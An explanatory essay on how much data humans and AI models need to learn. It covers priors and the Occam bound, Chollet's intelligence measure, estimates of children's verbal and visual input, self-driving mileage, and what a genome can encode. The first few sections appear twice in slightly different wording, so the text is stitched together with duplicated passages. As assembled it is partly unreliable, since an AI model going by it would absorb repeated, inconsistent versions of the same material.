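# Comparing how much data humans and AI need to learn, and what it reveals about priors

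## What sample efficiency means and what a prior does to it

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate that a person learns language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from trillions. Other comparisons give a gap of tenfold, or of a millionfold. The disagreement is partly about what to count and when to start counting, and partly about what each learner already knew or assumed when the count began, which statisticians call its prior.

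### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots a learner's score on fresh test cases against the number of examples it has had. Sample efficiency is measured by how many examples the learner needed to reach a chosen score on that curve. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defines it more loosely as how much data a learner must see in a domain "in order to operate fluently and competently". This definition leaves the threshold open, and the choice of threshold can determine which learner ranks as more sample-efficient.

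For example, Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented object categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network, a common type of image-recognition program. Each learner saw six pairs of pictures, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. When size defined the category and the pairs were easy to compare, the children scored 69%, 88% and 100% as the labels increased, while the network scored 91%, 90% and 90%. So at a threshold of 90% the network needs one labelled pair and the children need six, but at 95% the children still need six and the network never reaches the threshold. Each of the children's scores comes from only about eight children, and across the whole experiment extra labels made no reliable difference to the children. I would therefore not rely on the exact figures, but the point that the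 comparison depends on the threshold doesn't rest on them.

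## What sample efficiency means and what a prior does to it

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate that a person learns language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from trillions. Other comparisons put the gap at tenfold or at a millionfold. Some of the disagreement is about what to count and when to start counting. The rest is about what each learner already knew or assumed when the count began, which statisticians call its prior.

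### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots a learner's score on new test cases against the number of examples it has seen. To measure sample efficiency, we choose a score and read off the curve how many examples the learner needed to reach it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defines it more loosely as how much data a learner must see in a domain "in order to operate fluently and competently". This definition doesn't set a specific score, and which learner is more sample-efficient can depend on the score chosen.

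Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented object categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network, a common type of image-recognition program. Each learner saw six pairs of pictures, of which one, three or all six were labelled. When size defined the category and the pairs were easy to compare, the children scored 69%, 88% and 100% as the number of labels increased, while the network scored 91%, 90% and 90%. To reach 90%, the network needs one labelled pair and the children need six. To reach 95%, the children still need six, and the network never reaches it. The exact figures deserve little weight, because each of the children's scores comes from only about eight children, and extra labels made no reliable difference to the children across the whole experiment. But whenever two learning curves cross, which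 learner needs less data depends on the threshold chosen.

The unit matters at least as much. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), close to a millionfold difference. If sights and sounds count too, he puts the human total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which brings the difference closer to a thousandfold. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar games for people and AI systems, measures efficiency in moves and calls this action efficiency. Reasoning between moves isn't counted, so a system that computes for an hour before pressing a key has used one move.

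It can even be unclear what counts as data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and other board games, used no human games but played about 40 million against itself. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls that number very important for understanding the system. AlphaZero was an extremely slow learner if we count every game it played, but as efficient as a learner can be if we count only the games others had to supply.

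How much data a learner seems to need also depends on when counting starts. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. If we count from birth, the total is more than 90,000 hours (16 years at 16 waking hours a day), over 4,000 times as much. He argues that the makers of self-driving cars have still used at least a thousand times more than that. Both starting points are valid, but they measure different things, because only the count from birth includes the experience the teenager brought to the first lesson.

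### Priors and inductive biases

In Bayesian statistics, a prior gives each hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any data from the task. An inductive bias is broader. It is anything in a learner, such as its structure, starting state or learning rule, that makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and is asked for another valid string. Two learners can give different answers that both fit this evidence. One answers "3,4 -> 5" because it thinks in terms of the number line, and the other answers "3,4 -> 3" because it prefers strings that reuse the characters it has seen.

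A vast number of rules fit any finite set of examples but disagree about unseen cases, so a learner cannot choose between them from the examples alone. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner does equally badly on unseen cases when its performance is averaged over all possible target rules. A learner can beat chance only if it favours some rules over others and those rules happen to be more likely in the world.

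In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured a prior of this kind. A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. They set the weights at random many times and recorded which rule the network computed each time. The share of random settings that produce a rule is the network's prior probability for it. Each rule gave yes-or-no answers to inputs of seven binary digits, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible rules. Each learner was given the right answers for 64 inputs and had to predict the other 64. A learner that picked at random among all the rules that fit the first 64 did no better than chance on the rest. Ordinary networks, whose prior leans heavily towards simple rules, predicted well when the true rule was simple and poorly when it was complex.

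They also weakened the bias by drawing the random weights from a wider range. The networks then did much worse on simple targets, even though the simplest rules were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average rule. Complex rules outnumber simple ones exponentially, and the weakened preference for simple rules was too small to offset this. So whether a prior is strong enough depends on how many rival rules there are.

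Griffiths and colleagues write that data inefficiency "ultimately reflects inductive biases". Inductive bias is defined so broadly here that the claim seems true by definition. A more informative claim would identify which bias a learner lacks and how the learner might have acquired it.

### What a prior is worth in examples

Learning theory puts a price on a prior through a result known as the Occam bound. The simplest version assumes that the examples contain no mistakes, that they come at random from the same source as the later test cases, and that the true rule is among those the learner considers. Write ε for the error rate one is willing to accept, δ for the acceptable chance that the learner misses that target, and P(h) for the prior probability of the true rule. A learner that always picks the most probable rule consistent with its examples will succeed if the number of examples,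 m, satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof bounds the chance that a bad rule fits the data by luck. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance below 1 − ε of agreeing with any one random example, so it agrees with all m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) complete the proof for a learner that considers all rules equally likely. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains how to handle unequal priors. Each rule h gets a share P(h)δ of the total failure probability δ, and the shares add up to no more than δ. A bad rule is therefore allowed a higher chance of surviving by luck if its prior is higher. Since the true rule fits every example, the rule that the learner picks has a prior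 at least as high as the true one, and the formula follows.

If ε = δ = 0.05, the learner should be right on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The formula then gives about 1,450 examples if the true rule has a prior of 1 in 2^100, and about 200 if the prior is 1 in 1,000. Each doubling of the true rule's prior probability, or one bit, reduces the number of examples needed by about 14. The term "bit" is fairly literal here, because one can build a prior that halves with each extra binary digit needed to write a rule down. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) states a version of the bound in terms of program length, where shorter programs need fewer examples.

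Learning from noisy data takes more examples. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) gives a version for data with errors, in which the 1/ε becomes 1/(2ε²). Keeping a rule's true error within 0.05 of its error on the examples then takes about 140 examples per bit instead of 14, so a good prior saves more examples when the data are noisy.

The bound gives a number of examples that is enough even in the worst case, so a real learner may need far fewer. For the 128-input task, with every rule equally likely, the bound is more than 1,800 examples, although a learner that saw each input once would know the whole rule after 128. McAllester's guarantee holds for any prior, true or not, but it is weak when no rule with a high prior fits the data. If a prior lowers the true rule's probability from 1 in 2^100 to 1 in 2^200, the bound rises from 1,450 examples to about 2,830. Each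 halving of that probability adds as many examples as a doubling removes. The formula also ignores computation, because it assumes that the learner can find the best rule however long the search takes.

### The levels of learning

A prior usually comes from an earlier, slower round of learning. Researchers call the slow process the outer loop and the fast process that uses its results the inner loop. For people, evolution shapes bodies and brains over many generations, a lifetime of experience builds on that, and learning a single task, such as driving, builds on both. As they learn, people also pick up overhypotheses, which are general knowledge about what kinds of rules tend to be true.

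Engineers first choose a language model's network structure and learning rule. Pretraining, the first training stage, uses by far the most text. The network predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning further adjusts the pretrained model's weights using a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and reward. It might attempt a mathematics problem many times while a program checks the answers, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Patel puts the number of attempts at hundreds to thousands per task, where a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

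In in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples or feedback in its input, without any change to its weights. Once that input is gone, what the model learned is lost unless it was stored some other way. Griffiths and colleagues treat this ability as a form of meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns a new one quickly.

There is more than one way to line up the two sequences. A LessWrong essay of June 2026, the one Byrnes was discussing, treats childhood as a pretraining run of nearly two decades and driving lessons as fine-tuning. Others would have pretraining stand in for evolution as well. Patel objects that the human genome is far too small to hold anything like a trained model's weights, and thinks evolution's contribution is closer to good settings for the learning process and good definitions of what counts as an error. The choice determines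 how to count pretraining's trillions of tokens. They are data if pretraining corresponds to a childhood, but part of the prior if it belongs to the outer loop, in which case a model that learns a new notation from one example is a very efficient learner.

Griffiths and colleagues add that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from the same kind of network trained from scratch. Describing a neural network's prior therefore means little without specifying the stage of training.

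### Two proposals for a fair comparison

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed to put priors into the definition of intelligence itself. A developer with unlimited training data, or with freedom to build in knowledge of the task, can "buy" as much skill as the budget allows, so a high score is weak evidence of an ability to learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Each task contributes, roughly,

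(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

All the terms except skill are fractions of a single quantity, the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the learner's starting state already supplies. If the solution takes 1,000 bits and the starting state leaves 400 of them to specify, the learner's priors are 0.6. Experience is the sum, over every step of learning, of how much the new data could have reduced the part still to be specified. Repetitions add nothing once a learner has absorbed the data, but each one counts for a slow learner that still needs it. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both the starting state and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly. It is zero if that program already works on the test, so a system gets no credit for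 merely fitting its training data.

Nobody can evaluate this formula for a child or a chatbot, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical, so he sets conditions for comparing learners instead. They should be able to learn the same tasks, start with similar prior knowledge, and be compared at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach. The learner that reaches that level with the least experience is, by his definition, the most intelligent. His test, a set of grid puzzles called ARC, assumes only core knowledge, the basic expectations about objects, space, number and agents that people have from infancy.

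The condition that priors be similar is the hardest to enforce, because a model trained on much of the internet has knowledge far beyond a test's stated assumptions. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the ARC tests, examined Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct code linking numbers to colours in the puzzles, though the prompt had not mentioned that code.

There is also a difficulty inside Chollet's scheme. He wants to control for knowledge of the world but not for priors about how to learn, since those, in his view, *are* the intelligence that the test should detect. He grants that the line between the two is partly subjective, and that the brain's machinery for finding its way around a flat surface could fall on either side. The formula does not settle the matter, because it counts whatever the whole starting system contributes to a solution, learning procedure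 included. Two researchers could agree on every measurement of a child and a machine and still disagree about whether the child learns better or merely started with more. (*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to efficiency at all, but accepts efficiency as a sign of it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful.)

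Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, worries about a different error, mistaking the effects of an awkward test for a lack of ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between what a creature knows and what its behavior shows. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. For "species-fair" comparisons, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving humans machine limits, and adapting the task to each, though no single test has to do all three.

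He gives an example of each. Image-recognition networks make absurd mistakes on pictures with alterations too small for people to see. When researchers first passed the pictures through a model of the human retina, the alterations that still fooled the networks also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly. In another study, people who had to choose from a fixed list of labels, as a network must, agreed with the network's strange labels for patterns of noise more often than chance. People's ability to recognize an image fragment also drops suddenly once the fragment gets too small, and networks seemed not to show this drop until researchers tested them on fragments selected by the networks themselves. Some differences remain after such adjustments. For example, networks that easily learned other visual relations stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the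 same.

Most of these cases concern what a trained system can recognise, not how much data it needed. One bears directly on priors because it shows that a bias that looks built in can come at least partly from the training data. When shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people answer "cat" and many networks answer "elephant". But networks trained on images whose textures gave no clue to the object learned to classify by shape, as people do.

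Qiu and Leong designed their experiment with children around Firestone's criteria. The network beat the children at learning size categories from one labelled pair, but the children did better with shape categories. In the easy-to-compare condition, they scored 100% from one labelled pair, while the network scored 53%, barely above chance. Children are known to favour shape when they learn what a word refers to, and a prior that suits the task should give them this kind of advantage. However, the learning conditions were not fully matched. For unlabelled pairs, the network's training still included a signal of whether the two objects were of the same kind, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The network also went through its training 200 times, while the children saw each pair for six seconds.

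### Whether a ratio means anything without a prior

The LessWrong essay takes the sceptical view that sample efficiency is "poorly defined without a specification of priors". The same network design appears to learn very slowly from random weights and quickly from a pretrained state, so a ratio of the data a person and a machine need reflects both how good the learning method is and how large the head start is. The essay claims only that priors account for many of the most extreme examples, not that they explain the whole gap.

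This seems right as a point about learning algorithms, and the Occam bound makes it hard to deny. If two learners follow the same procedure, one can still need over a thousand more examples than the other just because it gave the true rule a lower prior.

But a ratio can also compare whole systems with the available data held fixed, and such a comparison is valid without dividing the result between prior and algorithm. Byrnes makes one for driving. He agrees that 30 hours of driving lessons can't fairly be compared with a company's whole training set, so he allows the machine a childhood's worth of data as well. No known general-purpose algorithm, he says, could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then take 30 hours of lessons and drive like a person. The essay's author is less sure that existing methods are missing much. The author gives about a 60% chance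 that a greatly enlarged version of one could learn to drive as well as a human from around two years of varied driving, but nobody has run either experiment.

Patel questions whether pretraining only gives models the head start that evolution gave humans. If it did, a pretrained model should learn a new skill from few examples, as an educated adult does, yet he points out that AI companies still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill. This is an observation about industry practice, not a controlled measurement, but it is the right evidence to examine because it concerns the data a model needs after it already has its prior.

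He also separates sample efficiency from cost. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, but a model can do that reading once and spread the expense over billions of sessions. For a company deciding whether to train a model, the total number of tokens matters because of what it costs to train on them, whatever the model's prior.

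## How much data people and models receive

Patel gets his near-millionfold ratio by dividing one estimate by another. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Someone who is awake for 15 hours a day has had roughly 100,000 waking hours by the age of 18, which makes his total of 200 million words. At the bottom of his range for the leading models, 10 trillion tokens, the ratio is 50,000, and it reaches a million only at 200 trillion. (He treats a word and a token as the same thing. A token is usually a little shorter, but that error is small next to the others.)

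### Words

The upper part of Patel's range, in the hundreds of trillions of tokens, is a guess for which Patel cites no source. The June 2026 LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists published figures for four models: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing these by 200 million words gives ratios between 74,000 and 200,000. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well have trained on more.

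Recordings from children's homes help check the human figure. *Growing Up in a Digital World* recorded 84 two-year-olds at home and used software to count the words adults spoke near them. The average was 17,267 words a day, with a range of 4,228 to 34,418. Patel's assumption comes to about 30,000 a day, near the top of that range. At the average rate, a child would hear 113 million words by 18, a little over half of Patel's total. This estimate is crude because the software leaves out television and older children also read.

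Differences between homes matter more. At the lowest rate, a child hears 28 million words by age 18, and Llama 4 Scout's training text is 1.4 million times larger. At the highest rate, the training text is about 180,000 times larger. Some of this spread probably depends on which day the researchers recorded. Still, for words alone, a ratio in the hundreds of thousands is well supported, and a million is possible.

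Counting only the speech that adults direct at a child would raise the ratio further but leave out other words that children learn from. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested infants in a Tseltal Maya community, where adults seldom talk to babies. The infants knew common nouns, as well as greetings they could have learned only by overhearing other people.

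### Sight and the other senses

Children learn from much more than words. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, estimated how much visual data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow of data along the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes a second, which gives a total of roughly 10^15 bytes. He put a language model's training text at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. By these estimates, the child has received about fifty times as much data as the model. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and acting in the world, not from language.

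Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive and imagine, and that the world is much richer than words can express.

LeCun's figure for the eye was probably too high. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) examined the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. According to Live Science, the researchers calculated that the 100,000 such cells in a guinea pig's retina transmit about 875,000 bits a second. People have about ten times as many, so the researchers estimated that the human retina transmits roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 10 bits a second per nerve fibre. LeCun's figure of 20 megabytes a second works out to 80 bits a second per fibre.

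The LessWrong essay repeats LeCun's calculation with the lower rate. It adds only a fifth for the second eye, since both eyes see much the same scene, which gives a total of 12 million bits a second. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds and so has received 2.4 × 10^15 bits. The essay compares this with a corpus (a body of training text) of 40 trillion tokens. Each token takes 16 bits to store but carries only about 4 bits of information, because English is so predictable. The corpus therefore holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits of information, and the child has received about 15 times as much. If the text is measured by its stored size instead, the child has received only about four times as much.

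The essay's author guesses that hearing, touch and the sense of movement might double the child's total. But a child sees the same rooms and faces day after day, and the calculation doesn't remove that repetition. The author estimates in the end that the child receives about ten times as much data as a frontier text corpus contains. Even that may be too high, because the figure of 4 bits per token assumes very good compression of the text, and nobody has compressed a childhood of vision equally well.

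LeCun has also revised his estimate that a child receives fifty times as much data as a language model. At a conference in Paris in 2026, he put a four-year-old's visual input and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes each, as The Next Web reported in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. For the child, this works out to around 14 million bits a second, close to the rate in the essay.

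The optic nerve is also only one of several places to measure visual input. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the six million cones in one eye, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, and that the optic nerve could carry at most about 100 million. *The restless brain* estimates that only one million bits a second leave the eye and 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal.

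People act on very little of the data they receive. Zheng and Meister estimate that they process about 10 bits a second across many kinds of behaviour. An expert typist copying English at 120 words a minute types ten characters a second, each carrying about one bit. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded looked at the cube for 5.5 seconds and had to identify one of about 2^65 arrangements, which is about 12 bits a second. Scientific American reports that, at around this rate, everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive.

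The table below compares the data a child has received by age 12 with the data in one corpus. It uses the essay's figures of 200 million waking seconds for the child and 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, for the corpus. The vision rows add 20% for the second eye, except LeCun's, which counts both eyes in full.

| What counts as the child's data | Child's total by age 12 | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|
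| Output of the cones (Zheng and Meister) | 4 × 10^17 bits | Child, 2,400 times |
| Optic nerve, LeCun's 2024 rate | 3 × 10^16 bits | Child, 200 times |
| Optic nerve, rate from Koch and colleagues | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | Child, 15 times |
| Optic nerve, rate from *The restless brain* | 2.4 × 10^14 bits | Child, 1.5 times |
| Arrival in the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 2.4 × 10^12 bits | Corpus, 70 times |
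| Information used in behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 2 × 10^9 bits | Corpus, 80,000 times |
| Words | 10^8 words | Corpus, 400,000 times |

The ratios in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about a billion. Most of that difference comes from where the data is measured, not from measurement error. Counts taken near the eye include a great deal that the brain discards, while counts based on behaviour may leave out things that people learn but cannot report.

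Zheng and Meister think that such unconscious learning adds little. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, which saw lines spanning a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. A kitten that adapted perfectly had learned log2(180/40), or about two bits. But the angle of lines is a very simple property of a scene. Learning what cups and faces look like from every side, and how they move, presumably takes many more bits, and it's closer to what LeCun had in mind.

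The choice of unit also explains why Patel's count of human sensory data leads to the opposite conclusion from LeCun's. Patel's total is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far fewer than models receive. Spread over 100,000 waking hours, 100 billion tokens is about 280 a second. If the eye sends 10 million bits a second, each of those tokens would represent about 36,000 bits, while a text token carries about four. The LessWrong essay claims that a child's non-verbal experience would match or exceed a frontier model's training corpus even in tokens, but its calculation is in bits and doesn't establish that.

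### Blind and deafblind people

Byrnes and Patel both point to blind people as evidence that human intelligence does not depend on the volume of sensory data. Byrnes believes that vision supplies more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%, though he gives these figures from memory and notes that the method of calculation is controversial. He considers people born blind, and deafblind people, just as capable as others except at tasks that need a sense they lack. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still have full general intelligence. Neither cites test results, but the claim about blindness is hard to dispute.

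Byrnes therefore wants any table comparing human and machine data to include blind and deafblind people. If he is right about each sense's share of the data, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about 2.4 × 10^13 bits, roughly a seventh of the information in the text corpus. If the LessWrong essay's guess is right and the other senses supply as much data as vision, the same child has still received about 15 times as much information as the corpus contains. So the strength of the argument depends partly on how much data touch, hearing and movement provide, which neither side has estimated carefully.

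A defender of the sensory account can also drop the emphasis on the volume of data. Blind children learn about solidity and space by handling objects, bumping into furniture and finding their way around rooms, and much of what sight provides may repeat those lessons. LeCun's position is compatible with this reply, because he holds that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, even a simulated one, and doesn't require sight. But this reply greatly weakens his comparison of bytes, since a person can apparently do without nearly all the bytes he counted. It supports only the weaker claim that some experience of acting in a world matters, which counting bytes can't test.

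The essay's tenfold estimate compares a child's full sensory stream with text alone. Byrnes also objects that developers train frontier models on images as well as text, so a count that includes the child's vision should include the model's images. He guesses that this would add a lot to the model's total.

### Learning to drive

Comparing people and machines at driving avoids some of these problems because both do the same task. A learner who takes 30 hours of lessons at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 900 miles. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. These totals are about 220,000 and 11 million times the learner's distance.

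Counting the teenager's whole life, as Patel does, makes the gap much smaller. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is 6.7 million hours, about 70 times the waking hours of a 16-year-old, and Tesla's is about 3,600 times those waking hours. Patel's figure of at least a thousandfold fits Tesla but not Waymo's road miles alone, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both totals measure distance driven, not how much of that driving the companies used for training.

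Teenagers and self-driving cars also have to meet different standards. A teenager who has just passed the driving test is still a fairly poor driver, while a company that removes the human driver needs a very low accident rate. The last improvements in reliability may take most of the data, because dangerous situations are rare. People also designed roads and signs for human eyes and habits, so the teenager's prior suits the task unusually well.

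Byrnes's version of the comparison already allows for the teenager's earlier experience. He says that if any known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of varied experience, somebody would have used it already, since that would have been "way way way easier" than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He rejects two possible explanations for why nobody has, that the resulting model would be too big for a car's computer or too expensive to run.

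The essay's author defends the first. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while a typical server for a frontier language model has about 1,128. The car can hold about 32 billion parameters if each takes four bits. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, which is nearly 5,000 times as many. A larger network generally needs less data to reach the same performance, so a company limited to a small one needs more miles of driving data to compensate. The author concedes that treating a synapse as one parameter is a rough comparison. Patel calculates that even unlimited size would cut a language model's data needs only about tenfold.

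Small on-board computers may well explain part of the enormous mileage. But this doesn't meet Byrnes's challenge, because a researcher could have a huge model in a data centre drive a simulated car, and nobody has shown one that learns as a teenager does. The author agrees with Byrnes more than the exchange suggests. The author accepts that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a model of the world that carries over to new tasks, but expects them to resemble existing methods and to need more computing power.

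### What the raw gap can settle

People draw very different forecasts from the same gap. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip could be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, though he bases this mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only a little on its sample efficiency. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the EA Forum, takes the gap as a sign that human-level AI is far away, because nobody knows how to close it. The LessWrong essay rejects both conclusions and predicts that familiar methods will close most of the gap, usually by using more computation. Patel thinks people and current models are on different learning curves. He finds it unclear whether models have become much better at learning from each example in the last few years, since so much of their progress came from more and better data.

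The counts are relevant to the cost of training. The rough size of the gap in words between people and models is also reliable, because no reasonable correction to the human figure would reduce a ratio of 100,000 to ten.

But the size of a corpus is the amount of text a developer used, which may be much more than the model needed. Text has been cheap, so developers have had little reason to use less. According to the LessWrong essay, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as having four times as much new text. People and models also end up with different abilities. A frontier model can discuss tax law in dozens of languages, while a 12-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher. Dividing one lifetime total by the other therefore doesn't compare them at the same task or level of skill.

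The ratio also can't show which learning algorithm is better, because it depends on each learner's prior too. Frank (2023) considers three possible explanations for children's greater efficiency, which may all be true. The first is that evolution shaped the mind before it received any data. To separate the effect of the prior from that of the algorithm, an experimenter has to change what the learner starts with and measure how much more data it then needs.

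## What evolution could have supplied

People often explain the data gap by saying that evolution was humanity's pretraining. On this view, a child starts life with hundreds of millions of years of learning already done, so comparing one childhood with a model's whole training set is unfair. We can partly check this claim, because most of the information evolution accumulated about building minds had to reach each child through DNA, whose capacity is known.

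### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or a little under 0.8 gigabytes. (*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, which is roughly the size if each base pair is stored as a full byte.) The useful part may be much smaller. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, cite an estimate that less than 15% of the genome is under detectable selection, but add that the rest could still hold a lot of information, spread thinly over many sites.

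The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, estimates that the brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections. Identifying the neuron at the end of one connection takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording the connections' strengths. A genome can list every connection only in a very small nervous system, such as that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections.

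Patel is therefore right that DNA can't hold anything like a trained model's weights. But the size of a genome doesn't limit how strong a prior it can carry. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" fits in one sentence, yet it fixes the wiring of a grid of any size. In terms of the Occam bound, a short rule can raise the probability of a useful hypothesis by far more bits than it takes to write the rule down.

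A small genome does limit how much arbitrary detail evolution could pass on. The human genome's 6.2 billion bits are about 1/26,000 of the information in a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens. A genome can therefore specify a layout that repeats across the brain, a learning rule or a reward, but not nearly as many facts as a language model learns in pretraining.

### Wiring rules and the genomic bottleneck

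Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck". Evolution can improve a brain only by changing the rules that build it, and he suspects that the bottleneck favours generic rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for instance, have quite similar wiring. He also notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so a small genome may be an advantage and not just a physical limit. The lungfish is weak evidence, though, because most of a long genome can be sequence that does nothing.

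He argues that most animal behaviour is inborn. A colt walks within hours and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves little time for even a clever algorithm to learn. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by the other species still dig like their biological parents. In other cases evolution seems to provide a framework that experience fills in. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore an open space, but what goes on the map depends on the space.

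In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, built a version of this in software. They briefly trained an ordinary network on a task, then trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to predict the strength of each connection from labels for the two neurons it joined. The genome's predictions became the large network's new starting weights, and the cycle repeated.

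On handwritten digits, a genome 322 times smaller than the network produced starting weights that scored 94% before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs in ten categories, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave a starting score of 76%, compared with 89% for a fully trained network and 10% for chance.

The networks with a CIFAR-10 genome then learned no faster than others. Their learning curves coincided when shifted to line up at the same score. So the genome gave these networks a head start but didn't change how they learned. They were still more sample-efficient by the usual measure, but they would have no advantage over a blank network that had already reached 76%.

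A head start on one task can also help or hurt learning on the next. Starting from the digit genome made a network slightly slower at learning to recognise clothes. Starting from the CIFAR-10 genome cut the training needed to learn house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the trained weights sped up learning by the same amount, so the genome held the features that carried over, despite being 92 times smaller than the weights. The benefit came from the network's early layers, which respond to simple visual features. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

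Compression also changed what the networks learned. In one test, a simulated cheetah earned reward for running forward. After ordinary training, it often moved in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, while networks started from a genome made it run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the networks started from a genome did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts. Networks started from a full copy of the trained weights learned much more slowly because they first had to unlearn their odd movements.

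These experiments show that simple wiring rules can encode real skills, but the rules compressed the networks only about fivefold to a few thousandfold, and a human genome would need to compress a brain several hundred thousandfold. The method also copies what each network learned back into its genome, as if children inherited their parents' memories, which natural selection can't do.

### How fast selection adds information

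The genome's capacity is only an upper limit, because selection also needs time to fill it with useful information. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, traces a simple argument for a limit on the rate to work in the 1950s. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has picked one in eight, which adds at most log2(8), or 3 bits, per generation. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 upper limit on how fast selection can add to the information expressed in some part of an organism, which is typically "a small fraction of a bit per generation".

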